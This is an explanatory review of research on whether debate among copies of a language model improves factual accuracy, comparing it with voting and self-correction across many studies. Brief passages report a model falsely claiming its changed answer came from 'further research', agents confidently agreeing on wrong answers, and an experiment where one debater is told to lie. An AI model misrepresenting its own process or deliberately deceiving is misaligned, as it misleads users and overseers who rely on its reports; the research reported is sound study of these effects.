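# Whether debate between language models improves factual accuracy, and why accuracy is not built into them

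## The two claims and the terms they use

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. They write fluently on almost any subject, but some of what they write is false. Since 2023, researchers have tried to reduce these errors by giving several copies of a model the same question. Each copy, or agent, gives an answer, reads the others' answers and revises its own. Researchers call this procedure multi-agent debate.

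One of the two claims is that language models answer more accurately after debating each other, as Du, Li and colleagues (2023) reported in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. The other is that accuracy is not built into language models, so a model that writes well may still make false statements.

Debate between language models usually beats a single answer but usually does not beat a plain vote among independent answers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, gave seven tests to a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. One copy alone averaged 72.1%, the best of nine debate set-ups averaged 73.8%, and a vote among five copies that never saw one another's work averaged 76.9%. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, found much the same across 23 models. Debate gained 3 to 7 points over a single answer wherever the models still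 made mistakes, but it tied with or lost to a vote that used as many answers. These are small models, which Ferreira and colleagues chose because the strongest models already get nearly everything right on the usual tests, leaving debate little to improve.

The claim that accuracy is not built into language models correctly describes how training works. It goes too far if it means that models can't be made accurate, because later training, access to documents and even how a question is asked can all raise accuracy, sometimes by a lot.

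### How a model produces an answer

A model writes one token, which is a word or a piece of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then samples, meaning that it draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" 44%, "the" 33%, "your" 15% and "that" 8%, so it will write "all" more often than any other word, but not every time.

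The probabilities come from raw scores, one score $u_w$ for each word $w$, and from a setting called temperature, $\tau$:

$$P(w) = \frac{e^{u_w/\tau}}{\sum_v e^{u_v/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 gives the figures above. At 0.5, the share of "all" rises to 59%, and at 0.1 it rises to 95%. At 10, the four words have almost equal shares.

A model produces an answer through many such draws, and each word drawn becomes part of the text from which it computes the next step. One different word near the start can therefore lead to a different sum or date. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in the autumn. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods, presented as fact, hallucinations.

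A language model often gives different responses to the same prompt even at temperature 0, the setting at which it always picks the most likely token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test in which a large Qwen model received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", both of which are correct. The responses vary because a server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding.

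### Two procedures called debate

Du and colleagues illustrate multi-agent debate with a school math problem. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. How many gems are there? One agent set up the wrong equation and got 225. Another calculated 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a correct total of 595. After the agents read each other's solutions, the first corrected its count of rubies but still miscounted the emeralds and changed its answer to 560, while the second stayed at 595. After one more exchange, both gave 595. No one outside the group judged the answers. The output is the answer the agents agree on or, if they disagree, the majority answer.

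Judged debate is older and has a different purpose. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. In their example, the question is where to go on vacation, and one debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska side objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali side replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A human judge, who may have thought of neither point, then picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. A debater who suddenly switches to Hawaii has conceded, whereas in the gem problem the debaters were supposed to revise their answers.

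Studies of multi-agent debate also measure how often the models end up right, while studies of judged debate measure how often the judge does. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) likewise separates debate used for oversight from debate used to generate answers. Success in one is weak evidence that the other works. Studies of judged debate use consultancy as a baseline, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge hears no opponent.

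### What debate has to beat

The easiest comparison for multi-agent debate is a single answer from one copy of the model. It is also the least informative, because debate adds more than an exchange of arguments. Each agent also gets a second attempt at the question, and the group produces several answers to choose from. Either might improve accuracy without any exchange. For example, the agent that miscounted the gems might have corrected its mistake on a second attempt without seeing the other agents' arguments.

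So researchers use two further methods. In self-correction, a model reviews and revises its own answer without new information or anyone else's answer, which measures how much a second look helps. In a majority vote, several copies answer independently and the most frequent answer wins. This is usually called self-consistency when one model supplies all the answers. Choi and colleagues point out that a majority vote is a multi-agent debate with zero rounds of exchange, so any improvement debate makes over the vote comes from the exchange.

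A debate among three agents over three rounds produces nine answers, so Ferreira and colleagues compared it with a vote among nine independent samples. An equal-compute comparison lets each method use the same number of answers or tokens, or the same amount of computation.

### The arithmetic of voting

Why should a vote help at all? Suppose a question has two options and each answer is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. For an odd number of voters $n$, the majority is right with probability

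$$P_{\text{maj}} = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

This is the formula behind Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result. If each answer is right 60% of the time, three answers are all right in 21.6% of cases and exactly two are right in 43.2%, so a majority vote of three is right 64.8% of the time. A vote of five is right 68.3% of the time, and accuracy approaches 100% as more voters are added. If each answer is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the vote less accurate. For example, when each answer is right 40% of the time, a vote of five is right only 31.7% of the time.

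With more than two options, the threshold depends on whether the right answer is the most likely one. If the right answer comes up 40% of the time and three wrong ones come up 20% each, a vote of five, with ties settled at random, is right about 51% of the time, compared with 40% for a single answer. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that when some wrong answer is more likely than the right one, a large enough vote will settle on a wrong answer almost every time.

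Voting over a model's repeated answers often makes a right answer less likely on hard questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples from each of two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for the first model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the second, because voting helped a lot on a minority of questions.

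The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but errors in samples from one model are not independent in the way it requires. Each sample is a separate draw, but all the draws come from the same probabilities, which favor the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. If a model is right 90% of the time on half of its two-option questions and 30% of the time on the other half, its average accuracy is 60%. A majority vote of five samples raises accuracy to 99% on the easy half but lowers it to 16% on the hard half, for an overall score of about 58% instead of the 68% given by the formula.

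Real models can be close to the extreme case. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) reports an experiment in which models predicted how individuals would vote. Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and Llama did so for 84 to 90%, so repeating the question could correct little. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), three models answered 150 questions 16 times each. When the majority was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 responses only 43% of the time. In the other cases, no way of choosing among the responses could have produced the right answer.

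*Odds Law* (2026) quantifies the loss. If the correlation between any two voters is $\gamma$, the vote share of $n$ voters is about as steady as that of $n/(1+(n-1)\gamma)$ independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

Mixing different models does not automatically solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The problem was milder in *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), which describes three ways of classifying speakers at council meetings, all using the same model but with different inputs. Between 24% and 30% of each method's errors were unique to it, and a vote among the three methods did better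 than any one alone.

### Recall, reasoning and reading

A score for factual accuracy can measure different abilities. Recall is producing a fact the model stored during training, such as a birthday. Reasoning is working out an answer, such as the number of gems, from information in the question. Reading is finding the answer in text that comes with the question, such as an article or a page of search results.

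Debate will probably correct arithmetic errors more often than errors in recalled facts. A model usually shows its working for a sum, so another agent can check the steps and find the mistake. If the model gives a wrong birthday, there is no working to check, and if it never stored the date, other copies of it can only guess too.

Studies still often pool them. Du and colleagues counted biographies, exam questions and the legality of chess moves as tests of factual accuracy. The average from Choi and colleagues includes arithmetic and a task about which chatbot replies people prefer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the vote's lead over the debate with the best average comes entirely from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. The remaining six tests average 73.2% for the vote and 73.4% for that debate. On the medical exam questions, perhaps the closest test to recall in the set, the debate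 was about a point ahead. For Llama 3.1 8B, the other model in the main comparison, the vote still leads by about two points without arithmetic. Ferreira and colleagues report their tasks separately. Compared with a single answer, debate raised accuracy by 6.6 points on multiple-choice exam questions but by only 1.0 on written biographies, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

Models also differ in these abilities. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives scores for several models that now have successors. Answering from memory, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4%, GPT-5 55.8% and Claude Opus 4.5 30.6%. With a supplied document, they scored 69.0%, 69.6% and 62.1%. The two tests used different questions, so Gemini's drop means little. Still, the gap between the best and worst of the three was 46 points from memory and under 8 with a document.

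### What "not built in" can mean

The claim that accuracy is not built into language models can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

They may mean that training does not aim at truth. In the main stage of training, the model predicts each next word in a stretch of real text, and the penalty is higher the less probability it gave to the word that actually came next. The penalty does not depend on whether the text is true, so if a false sentence is common in the training text, the model does best by predicting it. Cleaner text would help only in part, since Kalai and colleagues show that a model trained on error-free text can still produce errors. Developers then train models further, often specifically to reduce falsehoods, so this reading applies more to the model before that training than to the finished product.

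The claim that accuracy is not built into a model can also mean that the model has no single accuracy, because its score changes with the procedure used to get answers. In *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 20.6% of 1,000 short factual questions correctly with its written reasoning switched off. The score rose to 26.2% when the researchers filled the space for reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated many times. Nine in ten of the questions asked for a single fact with no steps to work out, and the filler contained no information, so the model already had the extra answers stored but the plain procedure had failed to retrieve them. Debate, voting and self-correction are also procedures in this sense, which connects the two claims.

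The third meaning is that fluency does not bring equal accuracy. Almost every current model writes smooth, grammatical prose, whether or not the content is true. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of 6,000 hard factual questions that penalises wrong guesses and lets a model decline to answer. In a 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, the company that publishes the results, Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, with 67% of the questions right. The questions are deliberately hard, so the third it got wrong or left unanswered is not an estimate of its error rate in everyday use. A tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate in the ranking, at 1%. That rate measures how often a model guesses instead of declining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly, so a model that knows very little can score very well by declining.

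## The 2023 experiments behind the claim

The claim that debate makes language models more accurate comes mainly from one set of experiments by Du and colleagues at MIT and Google DeepMind. They posted the results in May 2023 and presented an expanded version at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. Surveys still repeat the finding. For example, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states that models can reach a more accurate consensus by criticizing each other's reasoning over several rounds.

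### How the debates ran

Du and colleagues used three copies of gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. In each exchange, they pasted the other two copies' answers and working into each copy's conversation. They counted the independent first answers as round one, so their usual two-round debate had one exchange and produced six answers.

The revision prompts were mild, and no prompt gave an agent a side to defend. For school math, each agent had to answer again "using the solutions from other agents as additional information". For arithmetic, each agent had to use the others' opinions "carefully as additional advice".

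Small changes in the prompt's wording affected how quickly the agents agreed. After three rounds on school math problems, agents agreed 96.1% of the time if the prompt asked for an update based on the others' opinions, and 92.3% of the time if it presented those opinions as advice. The second prompt led to slower agreement but more accurate answers. Du and colleagues found the agents rather agreeable with both prompts and suspected that the cause was the training that turns a raw model into a polite assistant. Agents using a small Llama model without that training agreed on 74.3% of exam questions, while agents using the chat version of Llama 2 agreed on all of them.

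### Results on six tasks

Three of the tasks tested reasoning. The agents worked out sums with six whole numbers, solved school math word problems from a collection called GSM8K, and proposed the next move in a chess game. The chess program Stockfish scored the proposed moves. For the three factual tests, the agents wrote short biographies of 524 computer scientists, answered multiple-choice exam questions from a collection called MMLU, and named a square to which a given chess piece could legally move.

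| Task | One answer | Self-correction | Majority vote of six | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (%) | 67.0 ± 4.7 | 72.1 ± 4.5 | 75.0 ± 3.9 | 81.8 ± 2.3 |
| School math (%) | 77.0 ± 4.2 | 75.0 ± 4.3 | 81.0 ± 3.9 | 85.0 ± 3.5 |
| Chess move quality (Stockfish score) | 91.4 ± 10.6 | 102.1 ± 11.9 | 105.2 ± 5.9 | 122.9 ± 7.6 |
| Biographies (%) | 66.0 ± 2.2 | 68.3 ± 2.9 | none | 73.8 ± 2.3 |
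| Exam questions (%) | 63.9 ± 4.8 | 57.7 ± 5.0 | 67.0 ± 4.7 | 71.1 ± 4.6 |
| Legal chess moves (%) | 29.3 ± 2.6 | 38.8 ± 2.9 | 36.0 ± 2.8 | 45.2 ± 2.9 |

Debate has the best score in every row, but some of the leads are small for the number of questions. The figures after ± are standard errors, which show how much a score would typically shift with a different draw of questions. The exam test used only 100 questions. Debate gained 7.2 points there, and the standard error of the difference is

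$$\sqrt{4.8^2 + 4.6^2} \approx 6.6$$

so the gain is barely larger than one standard error and could easily be luck. By the same calculation, the gain over a single answer is about 1.5 standard errors for school math, 2.5 for biographies, 2.8 for arithmetic and 4 for legal chess moves. This treats the scores as independent. In fact every method faced the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison might have been more precise, but Du and colleagues did not report one.

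Debate's lead over majority voting is less secure. It exceeds two standard errors only on legal chess moves. The May 2023 version had no majority vote on any of the three factual tasks, so it compared debate on those tasks only with one copy working alone. On arithmetic, majority voting scored 69.0% in that version and 75.0% in the 2024 version, which cut debate's lead from about 13 points to 7. Neither version includes a majority vote for biographies, because there is no obvious way to take a majority among pieces of prose.

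Still, debate beat the vote in nearly all the extra tests in the 2024 version. Over three separate sets of 100 school math problems, debate averaged 83.3%, the vote 77.7% and a single answer 73.7%. With GPT-4, a stronger model, debate scored 88% on exam questions and the vote 84%. Ten agents debating for two rounds, which produced only 20 answers, beat a vote among 50 agents by four points on each of three tasks. On exam questions, the vote among 50 did no better than a vote among six. This consistency is better evidence than any one row of the table, though most of these tests again used 100 questions.

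### Why disagreement might help

Du and colleagues attribute the factual gains to the points where the copies disagree. In one test, they asked where the computer scientist Tomas Lozano-Perez was born. One copy wrote Spain and another wrote Havana, Cuba. After reading each other's answers, both wrote Cuba. The copy that changed its answer wrote that the change came from "further research", which it had no way to do.

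On this account, copies of a model give the same answer when the model has a fact firmly stored and different answers when it is guessing. Du and colleagues found it very hard to persuade an agent to abandon an answer that all the copies shared, while agents that had guessed changed their answers quickly. When asked how sure they were, agents reported high confidence in everything, so the researchers suggested measuring a model's confidence by how easily it is persuaded.

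Doubtful claims can also drop out of a biography during debate. In one debate, two agents wrote about Stephen Bourne, who created a widely used command-line program for Unix. One draft credited Bourne with an IEEE Computer Pioneer Award, and neither revised biography mentioned it. But a false claim spread in the same debate. One draft said that Bourne had also created bash, a later program that Brian Fox wrote. The other agent's draft did not mention bash, but its revision repeated the claim. The explanation is incomplete here, because an agent that says nothing about a claim has not disagreed with it.

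The agents seem to have used each other's reasoning. When they saw only each other's final answers, debate scored 63.0% on exam questions, about the same as a single answer. When they also saw the reasoning, it scored 71.1%. On arithmetic, including the reasoning raised the score from 77.5% to 81.8%.

### Right answers from wrong ones

In some debates, every agent started with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which a vote on the initial answers could not have done. Du and colleagues take this as a sign that debate does more than amplify a correct answer.

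In one of these debates, two agents calculated 23 + 19 × 22 + 22 − 7 × 9, which equals 400. One correctly reduced this to 23 + 418 + 22 − 63 but then gave the total as 460. The other counted the second 22 twice and got 422. After reading each other's solutions, both redid the sum and got 400. However, the agent that had answered 460 criticized the other for subtracting 63 from 22, which was a valid step, and missed the double counting.

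In a second debate, about a sum that equals 403, both agents had correctly reached 395 and only needed to add 8. They wrote 441 and 447, but after the exchange both wrote 403.

So debate can produce a right answer that a vote among the first answers could not. Reviewing answers without debate might have helped as much, and Du and colleagues also tested a group of agents that each reviewed their own answer before a vote. That group scored 76.0% on arithmetic, 80.0% on school math and 65.0% on exam questions, 4 to 6 points below debate on each. Debate's lead on each test is only about one standard error, and *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that agents revising alone did better than copies of one model debating.

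### Agreement on a wrong answer

Debate also led agents away from right answers. In one school math problem, Courtney reports that 48 people attended a concert, and Kelly says this overstates the true number by 20%. One agent solved 1.2*x* = 48 and correctly got 40. Another took 20% off 48 and got 38. The first agent called the other solution incorrect, but then adopted its method and changed its own answer to 38. Both agents gave 38 again in the third round.

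If all the agents make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to prompt a correction. In a problem about socks and dishes, the right total was 180, but both agents left out one boy's 60 dishes and got 120. They then confirmed each other's answer for two more rounds.

The agreement rates suggest that agents often agreed on a wrong answer. Du and colleagues report that agents agreed at the end of debate on about 89% of exam questions, but only 71% of the final answers were right. Even if every disagreement ended in a wrong answer, the agents would still have agreed on a wrong answer about 18% of the time. For legal chess moves, they agreed 96% of the time and were right 45% of the time, so they agreed on an illegal move about half the time.

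In the May 2023 version of their paper, Du and colleagues acknowledged that debates usually ended in a single answer that was not necessarily correct, and that the agents would confidently affirm it anyway. Later studies of conformity have looked at how often agents give up correct answers and why.

### How a chatbot graded the biographies

Writing biographies is probably the closest of the six tasks to what people usually mean by factual accuracy, but it also has the weakest measurement. Du and colleagues took a list of facts about each scientist from Wikipedia and asked ChatGPT whether the generated biography was consistent with each one. ChatGPT could reply yes, no or uncertain, and the score is the share of yes replies after excluding the uncertain ones.

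An agent can therefore raise its score by leaving out a doubtful fact, without knowing the right one. Many readers would welcome the omission, but it does not mean the agent got more facts right. The grader also checks only what is on the list. If an agent invents a prize in a biography and nothing on the list contradicts it, the score stays the same. The researchers pointed out this limitation in 2023. The grader would probably have missed the false claim about bash, since a list of true facts about Bourne is unlikely to mention what other people wrote.

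Du and colleagues checked 100 of ChatGPT's judgments by hand and found 93 correct. In six of the seven errors, ChatGPT was too strict, marking a biography as inconsistent with a fact when the biography had only left out part of that fact. This suggests that ChatGPT's judgments were mostly reliable, but the check did not cover false statements that ChatGPT never had to judge.

The choice of grader may matter too. *Observations for doing debate with models behind APIs* (2024), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes an attempt to repeat the biography test with newer OpenAI models. Different versions of the grading model gave very different verdicts, mainly because some replied "uncertain" much more often than others. One version of GPT-4 Turbo was the most lenient grader by default. Adding a sentence that told it to reply "uncertain" when a biography neither supported nor contradicted a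 fact made it the grader that gave that reply most often. A gain of 7.8 points under one grader might therefore be larger or smaller under another.

The post's author also found that the newer models switched sides too readily for a proper debate. They mostly copied each other's biographies, which the author attributed to training on human feedback. This is one person's informal replication with two agents, but it fits the agreeableness that Du and colleagues had already noticed.

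### Debaters who have to disagree

In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, also posted in May 2023, Liang, He and colleagues tried to prevent easy agreement by assigning sides. One debater gives an answer, another has to disagree with it, and a judge, normally another copy of the debaters' model, ends the debate once it finds a satisfactory solution. Although there is a judge, the aim is still a better final answer, as in Du and colleagues' experiments.

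Liang and colleagues wanted to fix a weakness of self-correction that they call degeneration of thought. Once a model has settled on an answer, reviewing it tends to produce more reasons for the same answer. In their example, a circle rolls once around the outside of another circle three times its size, and the problem is to find how many times the smaller circle turns. Dividing the larger circumference by the smaller gives 3, and a model reviewing its own work confirmed that answer. The correct answer is 4, because the trip around the larger circle adds a turn. The debater told to disagree pointed this out, and the judge accepted it.

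On 200 trick questions of this sort, GPT-3.5 got 26.0% right with a single answer, 27.5% with self-correction, 29.5% with a majority vote and 37.0% with debate. GPT-4 alone got 51.0%. Debate also improved translations of ambiguous Chinese sentences. When translating a sentence that literally describes eating up an enemy division, GPT-3.5 kept the literal meaning even after reviewing its work, while debate produced "eliminate". For sentences with ambiguous words, human raters gave GPT-3.5 an average of 3.14 out of 5 on its own and 3.78 with debate. GPT-4 on its own averaged 3.41.

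The procedure needed careful tuning. A moderate instruction to disagree worked better than an order to disagree on every point, and adding a third or fourth debater lowered the quality of the translations. In debates between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, a GPT-4 judge chose GPT-4's translation 136 times out of 200 when GPT-4 went second and 120 times when it went first. Liang and colleagues interpreted this as bias toward the judge's own model, but GPT-4 is also the better translator, so some of those choices may have been correct.

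Du and colleagues later ran this procedure on their own tasks, and it did worse than one copy of the model answering alone. It scored 51.5% on arithmetic, 61.0% on school math and 46.0% on exam questions, compared with 67.0%, 77.0% and 63.9% for the single copy. The difference probably comes from the questions. Liang and colleagues chose problems on which the obvious answer is usually wrong, so a debater who must reject it usually helps. On ordinary school math, the first answer is right about three-quarters of the time, so the same debater usually has to argue against a correct answer.

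In *A Debate-Driven Experiment on LLM Hallucinations and Accuracy*, Li, Bagade and colleagues (2024) told one debater to lie. The debaters were copies of GPT-4o mini answering questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around falsehoods that people commonly repeat. The honest debaters knew that there might be a saboteur but not which one it was, and after two rounds one of them chose the final answer. Accuracy was 61.9% for the baseline and 78.7% for groups of three that included a saboteur. Groups of four and five scored 77.7% and 78.9%.

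A gain of 17 points is large, but the experiment can't show that the saboteur caused it, because Li and colleagues did not run the same debate without one. The gain could just as well come from having several honest copies. They also barely describe the baseline, which has no data for two categories of question that the debates covered. In the history category, the baseline scored 100% and every debate scored zero, which suggests that the category had a handful of questions at most.

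### Other variants and a larger replication

Several early variants changed who took part in the debate or how they communicated. Du and colleagues paired ChatGPT with Google's Bard on 20 school math problems. Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone solved 14, and the pair solved 17 after debating. Telling the agents to act as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician raised the exam score from 71.1% to 74.2%. Both results are too small to be strong evidence on their own.

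The survey *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023) describes a procedure called LM vs LM that is closer to cross-examination than to debate. One model makes a claim, and an examiner model questions it over several turns to find factual errors. In *Let Models Speak Ciphers* (2023), agents exchanged embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model, instead of text. That study reran Du and colleagues' debate on a large Llama 2 model as a baseline, but all five of its tests measured reasoning, so it adds little on factual accuracy.

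The largest early replication also tested only reasoning. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) used the same prompts and the same version of gpt-3.5-turbo as Du and colleagues, but ran them on all 1,319 school math questions in GSM8K's test set instead of 100. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time, and one exchange of debate raised this to 83.2%. With so many questions, a gain of 6.5 points is more than four standard errors, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. A second exchange did not help, and accuracy was 83.0%.

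Debate's advantage over the vote disappeared when both used the same number of answers. Huang and colleagues point out that the vote in the original comparison used only three answers, fewer than the debate. When they increased this to nine, the number in a debate with two exchanges, the vote scored 88.2%.

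## Debate compared with voting and self-correction at equal cost

Matching the number of answers, as Huang and colleagues did, is only one way to make a comparison equal, and it doesn't account for how much the agents read. If each of $N$ agents reads $K$ answers per round, the group reads $N \times K$ answers per round. In *The Cost of Consensus*, ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B worked on hard school math problems over three rounds. They wrote about 2,400 tokens per problem whether they debated or revised their answers alone, but they read about 15,800 tokens when debating and about 3,100 when revising alone. Debate therefore used 3.4 times as many tokens in total for the same number of answers.

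Counting every token equally overstates the resources debate uses, though, because a computer can process a whole prompt at once but has to write an answer one token at a time. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) instead estimated running time from the number of calculations and the time needed to load the model's weights from memory. Debate's estimated resource use is lowest when only answer tokens are counted, because that leaves out the tokens the models read.

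Smit and colleagues' *Should We Be Going MAD?* (2023) also found that debate did not reliably beat other ways of combining several answers. Wang and colleagues (2024) found that one agent with a detailed enough prompt could match a discussion among several. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) point out in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* that both studies were limited, since Smit and colleagues concentrated on medical tests, and Wang and colleagues used only three sets of questions and a prompt tailored to them.

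### Debate against a plain vote

Choi and colleagues published a broader comparison in August 2025. Five copies of a model answered questions from seven collections, then either voted immediately or debated for two, three or five rounds before voting. Depending on the debate, each copy read all the other answers, each read only some of them, or one central copy combined everyone's answers. The vote used five answers, while even a two-round debate in which every copy revised used at least ten.

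Voting still beat debate on average, with both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. One copy of Llama scored 62.0%, the vote 72.4% and the best debate 69.9%. Longer debates did worse. When every copy read all the others' responses, Llama's average fell from 69.3% after two rounds to 67.6% after five, and Qwen's fell from 73.8% to 70.5%. Debates through a central copy were the least accurate, and for Llama they scored below one copy working alone. Choi and colleagues explain why voting does so well with a mathematical model in which debate does not change each copy's expected chance of being right.

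Zhang and colleagues tested five published debate methods on nine question sets with four models, allowing about six model calls per question. With GPT-4o-mini, voting beat Du and colleagues' debate method on six of the seven tests that allowed voting, by margins from 0.7 points on school math to 7.4 points on MMLU exam questions. Debate won by 1.4 points on the seventh, which used competition-style math. On that test, Liang and colleagues' method, in which one debater has to disagree, scored 51.9%, while a single step-by-step answer scored 72.9%.

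Wunderlich and colleagues found a small advantage for debate. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and tried many settings of each method, using up to about 20 times the computation of a single step-by-step answer. A single answer was right 64.3% of the time. The best voting setup used ten answers and scored 68.7%. The best debate setup used eight answers, from four agents over two rounds, and scored 70.0%.

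Another method, mixture-of-agents, did better still, at 71.4%. Several copies of the model answer the question, then another set reads all those answers and writes new ones. After a few of these layers, one last copy writes the final answer. The best setting used three layers of five copies plus the final copy, for 16 answers in all. This isn't quite a debate, because no copy defends or revises a position, but the copies do read each other's work. Each layer reads only the layer before it, whereas debaters keep earlier exchanges in their prompts, which grow longer every round. Wunderlich and colleagues suggest that this may be why the mixture kept improving as they enlarged it, while debate stopped improving at four agents.

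Debate beat the vote by 1.3 points, and the mixture beat it by 2.7. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference between debate and the vote is about 2.1 points if the two scores are independent, so debate's lead is about 0.6 standard errors and the mixture's is only about 1.3. Wunderlich and colleagues also chose each method's best setting on the same questions they used to compare the methods. This favors debate and the mixture, which have two numbers to adjust (how many copies and how many rounds or layers), while a vote has one. They reply that neighboring settings, a second test and a smaller model showed similar patterns. The case for the mixture is therefore fairly good, and stronger than the case for debate.

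### Facts and reasoning

*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods subject by subject, using 500 questions from each of several tests. Five models answered them, four small open models and GPT-4o-mini. The vote used five answers, and the debate used six, from three agents over two rounds. Debate's overall average was 0.5 to 1.3 points higher than the vote's for four of the models and 0.2 points lower for the fifth.

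These are the average scores of the five models on each test, in percent:

| Test | One step-by-step answer | Vote of five | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 76.2 | 76.1 | 77.2 |
| Harder exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 56.5 | 58.6 | 60.7 |
| Medical questions (MedMCQA) | 61.6 | 62.2 | 62.8 |
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 67.6 | 68.2 | 70.5 |
| Competition-style math (MATH) | 72.4 | 75.8 | 75.5 |
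| School math with large numbers (GSM-Hard) | 52.8 | 52.8 | 53.4 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 34.6 | 37.2 | 35.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that debate helps more with reasoning than with knowledge. This holds when debate is compared with a single answer, since it gained about 3 points on competition-style math and only 1 on MMLU. But the vote gained just as much on that math without any exchange. Compared with the vote, debate did best on the exam and medical questions. It beat the vote in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and test in the first four rows, but in only 6 of the 15 in the last three.

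One possible explanation is that voting already removes many calculation errors, because wrong answers tend to differ from each other while right ones match. On exam questions, copies of a model often choose the same wrong option, so voting changes little and an argument from another copy may help more. If so, debate could be better at correcting reasoning errors than factual ones and still improve on voting by less on reasoning tests than on exam questions.

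The leads are small, however. A two-point lead on 500 questions is a difference of ten questions, and all five models answered the same questions, so the 20 combinations are not 20 independent tests. The exam questions test reasoning as well as recall, since many of the medical ones describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis.

Results were also mixed on the 272 professional medicine questions in the comparison by Choi and colleagues, the most factual of its seven tests. With Qwen, the vote got 216 right and the nine debate set-ups got between 219 and 222. With Llama, the vote got 223 right, the best debate 218 and the worst 159. Debate was therefore three to six questions ahead with Qwen and at least five behind with Llama. The standard error of a single score on this test is between six and seven questions.

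Giving the agents different roles changed little. Qwen copies acting as a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer answered up to 229 of the medical questions correctly by debating, and 224 by voting. On school math, with different roles, voting scored 93.7% and the best debate 89.0%.

### How prompts and grading change the winner

Zhang and colleagues and Li and colleagues both tested Du and colleagues' debate method with GPT-4o-mini on MMLU, using about the same number of answers, but got opposite results. Zhang and colleagues found that voting scored 82.1% and debate 74.7%, while Li and colleagues found that voting scored 80.8% and debate 81.6%. The two studies differ by 1.3 points on voting and 6.9 points on debate, so most of the disagreement is about how well debate worked.

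The starting prompt is probably the reason. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the model got 65.3% right when simply asked for an answer and 80.7% when the prompt added "Let's think step by step." They used the step-by-step prompt for the vote but kept the debate methods' original prompts. The same model already scored 82.2% with Li and colleagues' plain prompt. Debate in the earlier comparison may therefore have started from worse answers and made up only part of the difference.

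This also explains why debate can do well against one baseline and poorly against another. With GPT-4o-mini, the five debate methods beat the plain prompt in 34 of 45 comparisons. But across all 36 combinations of model and test, no debate method significantly beat the single step-by-step answer more than 20% of the time. Adding a sentence to the prompt takes almost no compute, so a researcher who leaves that sentence out of the baseline can easily credit debate with a gain that better prompting would have produced.

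Li and colleagues also tested questions about images, where debate instead beat the vote by 2 to 5 points on average for all five models. But the vote combined step-by-step answers, which were sometimes much less accurate than direct ones. On questions about medical images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 45.4% when it answered directly and 26.0% when it reasoned step by step. Debate scored 42.6%, well above the vote's 27.0% but below the direct answers.

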